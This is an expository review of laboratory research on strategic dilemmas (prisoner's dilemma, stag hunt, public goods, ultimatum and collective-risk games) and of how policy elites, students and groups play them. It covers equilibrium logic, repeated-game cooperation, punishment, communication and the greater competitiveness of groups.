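# Experimental evidence on how policy elites play strategic dilemmas

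## Strategic dilemmas, equilibrium predictions and policy elites

A strategic dilemma is a situation in which each side's result depends on what the others do, and choices that make sense for each side separately can leave all of them worse off. Two rival states that arm against each other face such a dilemma, as do neighbors who each leave the upkeep of a shared road to the rest. In game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, researchers model them as games with a few players, a few moves and a table of payoffs, and work out what the players should do. Researchers have had real people play these games since 1950, mostly students. A smaller and more recent group of studies uses policy elites, people who make, negotiate or advise on public policy as a profession, such as legislators, diplomats, officials and senior military officers.

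Both lines of work compare what people do with the equilibrium prediction, which is what a game implies if every player cares only about the stated payoffs, reasons without error and expects the others to do the same. In several well-known games that prediction is bleak. One reason to test it on real officials is the forecast that any agreement between states to hold back advanced AI systems will unravel because each party will expect the others to cheat. That forecast is based on the logic of these games, and people much like the subjects of the elite studies would negotiate such an agreement and decide whether to keep it.

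### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and nobody can enforce a promise between them. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are traditionally called the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T = 5), the reward for joint cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for joint defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0). Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters often also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs meet that condition, since 2R = 6 and T + S = 5.

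If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two players who want only points will both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Joint defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is better, and doesn't need to predict what the other will do.

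Lowering T from 5 to 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation (3 against 2), and defection is still the best reply to defection (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players earn more in the first. Which one they reach depends on their beliefs. With these payoffs, a player does better to cooperate whenever the chance that the other will cooperate is above one half. The risk in a stag hunt is that players defect because they doubt their partner will cooperate, and reassurance can remove that doubt. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, by contrast, a player who is certain of the other's cooperation still earns more by defecting.

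### Known endings and open ones

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round, which seemed to undermine John Nash's equilibrium concept. Nash replied that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single one, and that it matters whether the players know when the series will end.

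When two players know they will play a prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, both defect in the tenth round because nothing follows it. In the ninth, they foresee this and know that cooperating won't change it, so they defect again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it works for any known number of rounds. It leads to the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of plans that are best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Each player earns 10 points over the ten rounds, compared with 30 if both had always cooperated.

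This argument requires much stronger assumptions than the one for a single play. Each player must be sure that the other is selfish and rational, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on. Players must also remain sure after eight or nine rounds of cooperation have contradicted this belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts that assumption among the least realistic in the theory. A small doubt is enough to upset the result. Suppose a selfish player's partner always defects, except for a small chance that the partner is someone who cooperates until betrayed. Defecting from the start earns 10 against the first kind of partner and 14 against the second. A player who cooperates until the partner defects, and defects in the last round regardless, earns 9 and 32. This second plan has the higher expected payoff if the chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds one in nineteen,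 about 5 percent.

With no known last round, backward induction has nowhere to start. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the present one. (In many models δ also covers patience, the weight a player gives to later payoffs.) Now suppose both players follow grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other defects once and defecting forever after. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

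R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now takes T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.75, the cooperator expects 12 points and the defector 8. At δ = 0.25, the cooperator expects 4 and the defector about 5.3, so cooperation fails. The punishment is credible because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

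The condition establishes that cooperation is possible, but permanent defection by both sides remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that critics have long complained that the theory gives no sharp prediction, and treat this as a reason to run experiments. Theory alone therefore does not predict that cooperation will collapse in an open-ended relationship.

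### Public goods and ultimatum games

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. With four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 2, each token contributed returns two tokens to the group but only half a token to its contributor. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing. If all four do this, each finishes with 20 tokens, rather than the 40 each would have if everyone contributed everything. A lone free rider among three full contributors finishes with 50 tokens, and the others with 30 each. With the same multiplier, the temptation to free ride is stronger in a larger group, because a contributor in a group of eight gets back only a quarter of each token.

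The ultimatum game is about dividing a gain rather than producing one. A proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, both take their shares; if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. A proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible.

LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, used a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer offers a share of a $100 prize while the responder names the smallest share they will accept. For a selfish responder, a demand close to zero is the safe choice because it earns at least as much as any higher demand, whatever the offer. The game also has other Nash equilibria. For example, if the responder demands $40 and the proposer offers $40, neither can gain by changing only their own choice. Theorists usually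 set such outcomes aside because they depend on a threat to refuse $39, which a purely selfish person would not carry out.

An ultimatum game is a crude model of negotiation because it allows one offer and no counter-offer. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, accept that it suits one-off bargains better than long relationships. LeVeck and colleagues defend the comparison with climate or trade talks by arguing that there, too, both sides can lose a great deal if they fail to agree, and the gains come later, if at all.

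### Three assumptions in one prediction

An equilibrium prediction assumes that players have selfish payoffs (they want only their own points or money), that they reason without error, and that they all expect one another to be selfish and rational too. Because any of these assumptions could fail, a departure from the prediction does not by itself show that people are irrational or that they are kind. The games depend on these assumptions to different degrees.

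| Behavior | Assumption it violates |
|---|---|
| Cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma, or contributing to a one-round public good | Selfish payoffs, or error-free reasoning. Expectations cannot explain it, since defection pays more whatever others do. |
| Refusing a positive offer in an ultimatum game | Selfish payoffs, unless the responder has misunderstood the game. |
| Paying to punish a stranger one will never meet again | Selfish payoffs. |
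| Offering 40 of 100 dollars | Selfish payoffs, or shared expectations: a greedy proposer who fears a refusal also offers more. |
| Cooperating early in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma | Any of the three. |
| Defecting in an open-ended game with δ above 0.5 | None. Mutual defection is an equilibrium there as well. |

Experimenters can design experiments that separate the assumptions. *Facing the Grim Truth* pairs people with a computer program that they know will play grim trigger. The program has no welfare for players to care about, and players can predict its moves, so a poor choice against it points to their own reasoning.

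Another tool is the guessing game that economists call a beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People who choose without thinking about the others pick 50 on average. One step of reasoning leads to 33, a second leads to 22, and repeating the step indefinitely leads to 0, the equilibrium. But 0 usually loses, because most people stop after a step or two. A good player has to reason well and also judge how many steps the others will take, which can mean choosing a number other than the equilibrium.

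### Who the elites are, and what scholars expected of them

In *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021) define elites narrowly as people in top positions in social and political structures, with the highest standing in their branch of authority and significant influence over social and political change. Their examples include members of legislatures, ambassadors and military representatives in defense ministries. Actual samples are broader. Of the 102 people LeVeck and colleagues recruited, 67 had high-level government experience, some as members of the US House of Representatives, but 27 were strategists in private firms and 8 came from think tanks and nongovernmental organizations. The 1,109 sitting politicians Sheffer and colleagues studied include American local officeholders, whose work has little in common with an ambassador's.

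Scholars had reasons to think that policy elites would play closer to theory than students do. Elites bargain for a living, and those who are bad at it tend to lose office or miss promotion, so practice and attrition should both make the remaining group more skilled. Research on professional tennis players, soccer players and traders had found that experienced people came closer to profit-maximizing play than novices. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013), in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, concluded from such research that experienced elites are more likely to make decisions rationally, although they are also more overconfident. Many formal models of legislatures had assumed that legislators are rational.

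Part of the expectation has direct support. In beauty contests, LeVeck and colleagues found their elites 29 percentage points less likely than 132 college students to guess as if at random. The elites were also more patient. Given twenty choices between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum in 60 days, they chose to wait about ten times, about three more than the students. But Hafner-Burton (2021) points out in *Elite Decision-Making and International Law* that elites vary a good deal, and some reason no further ahead than a typical student.

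Even so, elites may not defect more or accept lower offers. Patience works like a higher δ, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and people who read others well may notice that they are less selfish and calculating than the model assumes. The evidence from sport may also not apply to bargaining, because those contests have a single equilibrium for players to learn, while bargaining games have many. LeVeck and colleagues cite models in which learning moves bargainers away from the selfish prediction. In these models, inexperienced proposers do not know what others will accept, so they offer close to half. This rewards responders who demand a lot, and other players copy them. Sheffer and colleagues doubt the premise itself, because elected officials often do no better than other people on standard decision tasks and regularly misread public opinion, even though their seats depend on it.

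Experiments on elites could settle such questions, but they are hard to run. Hafner-Burton and her co-authors spent almost two years assembling their group of about a hundred by repeatedly asking personal contacts and then those contacts' peers. Officials have crowded schedules, staff who screen their mail, and good reasons to keep quiet about how they decide. *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk 2020) reviews studies with response rates from about 10 percent, in mail or online surveys of American legislators, to 90 percent, in a few studies of members of parliament. A low response rate does less harm if respondents resemble nonrespondents. Even then, a small sample limits how many versions of a scenario a researcher can compare, as Dietrich and colleagues warn.

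A test of selfish play also needs to offer players something to gain, but many officials may not accept payment. Some researchers let politicians earn money for a charity of their choice, which gives the decisions real consequences but makes it harder to tell what a selfish player would want.

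## Cooperation and punishment in laboratory dilemmas

Most subjects in laboratory dilemmas are students, and their behavior is the baseline for judging how officials play. Students cooperate more than the equilibrium prediction. How much more depends on the payoffs, how much they have practiced the game, and whether the players will meet again.

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled experiments that include six versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which partners met for a single round. By the seventh such round, cooperation ranged from 5 to 42 percent, depending on the payoffs. Across all the games in their data in which cooperation could not be an equilibrium, the rate fell with practice, from 34 percent of subjects at the first attempt to 14 percent at the seventh.

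Some early cooperation is therefore probably a mistake. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues compared how people played a public goods game with other people and with computers, and concluded that misunderstanding explains much of what looks like generosity. But misunderstanding may not explain all cooperation. In a 1996 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, cooperation stayed clearly above zero over twenty single-round games.

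The baseline rate of cooperation has also changed over time. In *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues combined American studies of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games run between 1956 and 2017 (511 studies with 63,342 participants, according to the *Supplementary Materials*) and found that cooperation rose. The rise was small. If half of the players had cooperated in 1956, the estimated trend would bring the figure to about 59 percent in 2017. The year of a study accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in cooperation rates. Cooperation rose even though Americans' trust in strangers fell over the same decades. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, found a steeper rise in 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019.

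In the American data, cooperation rates did not differ between students and non-students, or between economics and psychology students. But only 34 of the 660 samples consisted of non-students, so the data provide little evidence about adults in general and none about officials.

### Games with a known last round

Experimenters have long known that players cooperate in games of known length, even though players who reason by backward induction never should. They disagreed about what happens as players gain experience. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that students who played 25 ten-round games learned to defect sooner. On average, they meant to defect first in round 9.2 of the thirteenth game and in round 7.4 of the last. This backward collapse of cooperation from a known last round is called unraveling. Other researchers found that the first defection came later as players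 gained experience.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reconciled these findings in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They reanalyzed raw data from five earlier experiments and ran a new one with undergraduates at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games each. Each game had a known length of four or eight rounds, and players changed partners after every game. Players always earned 51 points each for mutual cooperation and 39 each for mutual defection. In the version with a large temptation to defect, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 87 points and the cooperator earned 5. In the version with a small temptation, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22.

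| Game | Cooperation in round one, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round one, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large temptation, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Large temptation, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Small temptation, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Small temptation, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Experienced players almost never cooperated in the last round, as the theory predicts. The theory's first-round predictions were badly wrong in three of the four games, and in the eight-round games they became less accurate as players gained experience.

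Two kinds of learning had opposite effects on cooperation. Beginners switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice they settled on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player using one cooperates until a chosen round or until the partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for good. In the eight-round game with the small temptation, 57 percent of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 89 percent in the last. This learning raises cooperation in the early rounds because players stop defecting haphazardly.

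The other kind of learning follows backward induction, as players try to defect one round before their partner does. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Overall cooperation in this treatment therefore rose from 48 percent in the first game to 61 percent in the eighth, which on its own would suggest that experience increases cooperation, but then fell to 52 percent in the thirtieth.

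To project how play would change with more experience, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated many more games. In three of the four treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. In the eight-round game with the small temptation, more than 80 percent of the simulated players still cooperated in round one after long experience, although the rate was still falling slowly after a thousand games. The payoffs accounted for the difference, since cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games when the researchers gave these same simulated players the large temptation.

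### Why a few cooperators can delay the collapse

A conditional cooperator cooperates as long as others do. As the ten-round example in the previous section showed, even a small chance of meeting one can make early cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The general rule comes from comparing the same two plans over N rounds. In the first, the player cooperates until the partner defects, but defects in the last round regardless. In the second, the player defects in every round. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability μ and otherwise always defects.

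Against a grim-trigger partner, the first plan earns (N − 1)R + T and the second earns T + (N − 1)P, so cooperating gains (N − 1)(R − P). Against a partner who always defects, the cooperator gets S instead of P in the first round and the same as the defector afterwards, a loss of P − S. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff if

μ(N − 1)(R − P) ≥ (1 − μ)(P − S),

which rearranges to

μ ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (N − 1)(R − P)].

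With the payoffs from the previous section, the required belief is 1/3 for a two-round game and 1/19, or about 5 percent, for a ten-round game. It falls because a longer game increases the gain from a good partner, while the loss from a bad one is still limited to a single round.

The New York games fit this pattern. As the required belief implied by their payoffs rose from 17 percent (small temptation, eight rounds) to 29 percent (large temptation, eight rounds), 32 percent (small temptation, four rounds) and 49 percent (large temptation, four rounds), late first-round cooperation fell from 88 percent to 57, 45 and 20 percent.

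Embrey and colleagues used a slightly different index, in which the cooperator keeps cooperating through the last round, and this gives higher thresholds. They chose the payoffs so that the two middle games, one with four rounds and one with eight, had the same threshold of about 41 percent. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between these games, so a longer horizon seems to help mainly because it makes cooperation worth more. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds, but if so, the eight-round game should have produced more first-round cooperation.

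The two-plan comparison overstates the case for cooperation because it ignores every plan in between, such as defecting two rounds before the end, which is the best reply to a partner who plans to defect one round before the end. It also assumes that anyone who is not a grim-trigger player defects from the start. This understates the case for cooperation, since a shrewd selfish player would imitate a cooperator for a while. Finally, the formula treats μ as given, although players revise their beliefs from one game to the next.

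David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson used a full equilibrium model in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) to show that uncertainty about a player's options, motives or behavior can explain the cooperation seen in experiments. In one version, there is a small chance that a player is a type who plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A selfish player who defects early reveals that they are not this type and loses the partner's cooperation for the rest of the game. Selfish players therefore imitate this type by cooperating until too few rounds remain for the reputation to be worth keeping. The number of rounds with defection has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game, so cooperation can fill most of a long game even if nearly everyone is selfish.

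Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly by varying the chance that a subject's partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat. Subjects cooperated most when that chance was one half, and the model predicted their play fairly well. A later experiment by Caleb Cox and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the model. They showed the first mover how the partner had behaved in an earlier game, and cooperation rose, even though this information should have removed much of the uncertainty on which reputation depends.

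An hour and a half in a laboratory is too short to show whether real conditional cooperators can stop unraveling altogether in the long run. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games online over twenty weekdays. For several days the first defection came earlier in the game, and then its timing settled. About 40 percent of the players kept cooperating as long as their partner did, even though the others exploited them. In a summary for Decision Science News, the team reported that players earned 84 percent of the highest possible total, and that in simulations cooperation unraveled without enough of these resilient cooperators.

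Embrey and colleagues found a weaker effect when they removed the most cooperative players from their own simulations. Mao and colleagues observed play for much longer, so their evidence is more useful for judging whether unraveling eventually stops. But it comes from one closed group whose members met repeatedly, and whose stability depended on a large minority who accepted losses. A 5 percent chance of meeting such a person may be enough to start cooperation, but sustaining it for hundreds of games seems to require far more such people.

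### Games with no known last round

In open-ended experiments, the subjects know the probability that another round will follow, and a random draw after each round decides whether it does. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found that this probability had only a modest effect. Their subjects typically played one such game per treatment. When Dal Bó and Fréchette combined 15 later papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, they found that people need practice before the prospect of future rounds changes what they do. They estimated first-round cooperation for one set of payoffs:

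| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

With experience, people thus cooperate more when future rounds matter and less when they do not. Cooperation also lasts beyond the opening round. When the game had a high chance of continuing, both players in experienced pairs were still cooperating when it happened to stop, whereas cooperation typically collapses near the end of games with a known length.

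The equilibrium condition from the previous section, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), is necessary but not sufficient for cooperation in practice. When it held, about half of the subjects cooperated in the first round, but the rate varied widely between games. In one game with a continuation probability of 7/8 and little to gain or lose from defection, 86 percent cooperated by the seventh game. In two others with the same continuation probability but a greater loss from being the only cooperator, about a third did.

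The equilibrium condition omits the sucker's payoff S because it assumes the partner is playing grim trigger. Real players are unsure of this, so they worry about S. A stricter test is whether grim trigger is the better choice when the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect throughout. If it is, game theorists call cooperation risk dominant. With the payoffs of the previous section, this test raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.6. By the seventh game, 56 percent of subjects cooperated in games that passed the stricter test, compared with 16 percent in games that failed it. Passing the test did not guarantee that most subjects would cooperate. Cooperation was high only where it was worthwhile even for a player who thought the partner would probably defect.

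Luck with early partners also affects cooperation. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually now facing someone else. They were also about 6 points more likely to open with cooperation after a fifteen-round game than after a five-round one. Two groups with the same payoffs can therefore come to cooperate at different rates if their members start with beliefs near the dividing line between cooperating and defecting.

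Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that patience, intelligence, altruism, gender, risk aversion or economic training systematically affects cooperation in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium, though some of these traits had appeared in only one study. The finding still weakens the expectation that elites will cooperate more than students because they are more patient.

People seem to cooperate in these games mostly for strategic reasons. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Players cooperated much less when they knew the round was the last, and few returned a partner's cooperation there. People also use simple strategies. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most of the strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers have estimated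 or elicited them.

### Mistakes and imperfect information

Grim trigger works badly when accidents happen. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 people at Harvard to play open-ended games with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each player's intended move one time in eight. Players saw their partner's final move but not the intended one. With this error rate, at least one of the two players' moves is reversed in nearly a quarter of rounds. Two grim-trigger players would still be cooperating after four rounds only about a third of the time.

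The subjects adapted by becoming more tolerant. In the noisy games that had a cooperative equilibrium, they kept cooperating 63 to 77 percent of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating. They were also somewhat more willing to try cooperation again after it broke down. In a survey afterwards, several said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

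In these games, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful ones did not retaliate against a first defection. Subjects cooperated between 49 and 61 percent of the time overall, compared with 32 percent in the noisy game that had no cooperative equilibrium. Frequent errors reduced cooperation. With the most favorable payoffs, subjects cooperated 78 percent of the time without errors, 82 percent with an error rate of one in sixteen and 59 percent with one in eight. A sizable minority always defected even where this earned little, perhaps because errors made it hard to learn what most other people were doing. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and counts it as successful.

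Players in this experiment saw every move correctly and could doubt only the intention behind it, whereas in many real disputes the move itself is in doubt. Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette gave players only a noisy signal of what had happened, and found that cooperation fell as the noise grew. In another experiment, two partners chose how much effort to put into a joint project and saw only whether it succeeded. Many cooperated at first, but far fewer pairs were still cooperating at the end. By contrast, when both players saw the same two reports, one on each player's move and each right nine times in ten, cooperation was no lower than with perfect information. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from such studies that imperfect information rarely prevents people from starting to cooperate, but in some settings makes it hard to keep cooperating.

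### Punishment

Players in a two-player game can punish a defector by defecting themselves without hurting anyone else, but in a public goods game, a contributor who stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts the other contributors. This helps explain why contributions in public goods games commonly start at around half of the endowment and decline round by round.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) studied costly punishment, in which players pay to reduce the earnings of specific members of their group. Players in groups of four received 20 tokens each per round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In some rounds, players could then see what each of the others had contributed and punish them. A selfish player would never punish in the last round, since there is no later benefit,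 and by backward induction would not punish earlier either. In groups that stayed together, average contributions were 38 percent of the endowment without punishment and 85 percent with it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, the figures were 19 and 58 percent.

A second experiment, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), never grouped the same two players twice, so no one could expect to benefit later from punishing. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from its target. Over six rounds, 84 percent of subjects punished someone at least once, which selfish payoffs cannot explain. About three quarters of the punishments came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones.

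Later work confirmed that punishment raises contributions. In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange combined 187 results from experiments that compared an incentive with a control condition. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations, which means the average person in a group with punishment would cooperate more than roughly three quarters of the people in a group without it. Rewards raised it by 0.51, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

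Incentives worked better when people had to pay to impose them. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a person who gives something up to punish appears to care about the group. They had also expected punishment by equals to work better than punishment by an authority, but found no difference. Punishment was most effective in groups that stayed together over many rounds.

Higher contributions do not necessarily leave a group better off, because punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the punished. In many short experiments, these losses outweighed the gains from cooperation. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). Punishment clearly raised earnings in the longer game, since players rarely have to punish others once the threat is believed.

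Players can also punish people who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In Boston, players punished free riders and hardly anyone else. In several other cities, including Athens and Muscat, they often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Some of this looked like revenge by players who had been punished earlier and could only guess by whom. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. This antisocial punishment was more common where people placed less weight on civic norms and where the rule of law was weaker, but correlations across 16 student groups cannot establish the cause. The differences between cities show that results from American or Swiss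 students are a poor guide to how a threat of sanctions will work everywhere.

### Communication

In theory, talk should not help in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs. In a stag hunt or an open-ended game, talk could help players settle on the better equilibrium.

In practice, communication helps in both kinds of game. Daniel Balliet's review *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) found an average effect of about one standard deviation, larger than the effect of punishment in the later review. Face-to-face discussion had more than twice the effect of written messages. The American studies that Yuan and colleagues collected also show a positive effect, though a smaller one. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, if half of the players in a study would otherwise cooperate, about 63 percent would be expected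 to do so with communication and about 60 percent with sanctions. These estimates compare studies that also differ in other ways, so they are less reliable than experiments that vary communication alone.

Part of the explanation is that talking reduces uncertainty about the other player. A subject's first choice normally predicts how much they will cooperate for the rest of a session. In one open-ended experiment with structured messages, it no longer did once the researchers controlled for whether a pair had agreed to cooperate. People who seem uncooperative may just be more wary when they don't know what their partner will do.

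Talk and punishment also work better together. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner studied groups that drew on a shared resource. Groups that could fine members but not talk lost much of the benefit to fines. Groups that could talk and agree on their own system of fines came close to the highest possible earnings, even after paying for enforcement.

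### Averting a shared catastrophe

In an ordinary public goods game, each contribution adds a little to the benefit. Some dangers have a threshold instead, so efforts that fall just short are wasted. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) modeled this in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Six students received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they lost it with a probability they knew in advance.

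A fair share was €20, which left each player with €20 for certain if the group succeeded. When the probability of loss was 90 percent, a player could expect only €4 if nobody contributed, so reaching the target was better. Yet only five of ten groups reached it, and the others typically came close. At a 50 percent risk, giving nothing had the same expected value as success, and one group in ten succeeded. At 10 percent, a player who gave nothing could expect €36, and no group reached the target.

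When players know the threshold, the game resembles a stag hunt. If the others contribute enough to bring the group within reach of the target, a player's own contribution decides whether disaster strikes, so contributing pays. Uncertainty about the threshold removes this incentive and turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. For example, ten players might each lose $15 if the group contributes too few chips, with each chip costing its giver $1. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has contributed 149, the last chip saves its giver $15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any number from 101 to 200, each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the giver and $1.50 to the whole group, so each player does better to hold back, although all would gain if everyone contributed.

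Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested this argument in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, with groups of ten who could propose targets and make pledges before they contributed. When the players knew the threshold, most groups avoided the catastrophe. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference, but when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, cooperation collapsed and players contributed less than they had pledged. In a follow-up study in 2014, they narrowed the range step by step. Once the range was small enough, players again had an incentive to coordinate, and groups often avoided the catastrophe.

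## Why groups compete more than individuals

Most of the players in the previous section decided alone and kept what they earned, but officials usually decide with colleagues and act for a ministry, a party or a country. Social psychologists have compared these two situations in the laboratory since the 1980s. In most of their experiments, groups that face groups compete more than individuals who face individuals. They call this interindividual-intergroup discontinuity, or the discontinuity effect. The psychologist John Thibaut chose the name to mark the contrast between the hostility common among groups and the mostly friendly people in them.

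### The standard experiment

A typical experiment uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which psychologists call defection the competitive choice. Some students play one against one, and others play in two groups of three. Everyone studies the payoffs, often talks to the opponent for a few minutes, and then chooses. In many versions the three members of a group first discuss the game among themselves and settle on a single choice. The payoffs apply to each person, so a group member can gain or lose exactly as much as someone who plays alone. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, used these payoffs, in credits that students could exchange for a reward:

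| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **Compete** | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

Competing always earns a side 20 credits more than cooperating and costs the other side 40, so in equilibrium both individuals and groups would compete. In practice, 43 percent of individuals and 69 percent of group members competed.

Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 such comparisons from 48 experiments and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. Four features of the experiments independently predicted the size of the gap. It was larger when group members decided jointly rather than separately, when the payoffs put the two sides in sharper conflict, and when players could talk freely. Talk makes individuals much more cooperative, as the previous section described, but it seems to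 help groups less, perhaps because they trust each other's promises less. Finally, the gap was smaller when researchers had the opponent repay cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition than when the opponent always cooperated or was free to choose.

Researchers have found the effect among Dutch and Japanese participants as well as American students. They have also found it without payoff tables, in diaries of everyday dealings, a negotiation task, and an experiment where groups traded folded paper figures.

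### Fear, greed and the pull of the group

A player in a prisoner's dilemma may compete out of fear of cooperating alone, which here would earn 20 credits instead of 40. Greed is another possible motive, since competing against a cooperator earns 80 credits instead of 60. Wildschut and Insko describe five explanations for why groups feel these motives more strongly. One of them is about fear: people distrust groups more than they distrust individuals, so they defend themselves by competing. The other four are about greed:

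- Members who would hesitate to exploit a cooperative opponent on their own can find social support for it in the group.
- A group offers anonymity, so no single member has to take the blame for a competitive choice.
- Members feel that they ought to favor their own group, and competing benefits it.
- Members can tell themselves that they are competing for their teammates' sake when they want the money themselves. Psychologists call this altruistic rationalization.

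All five explanations could be true at once. To separate fear from greed, researchers have independently varied whether players act alone or as a group and whether their opponent is an individual or a group. A lone player facing a group has more to fear, while a group facing a lone player has the support, anonymity and loyalty that may encourage greed.

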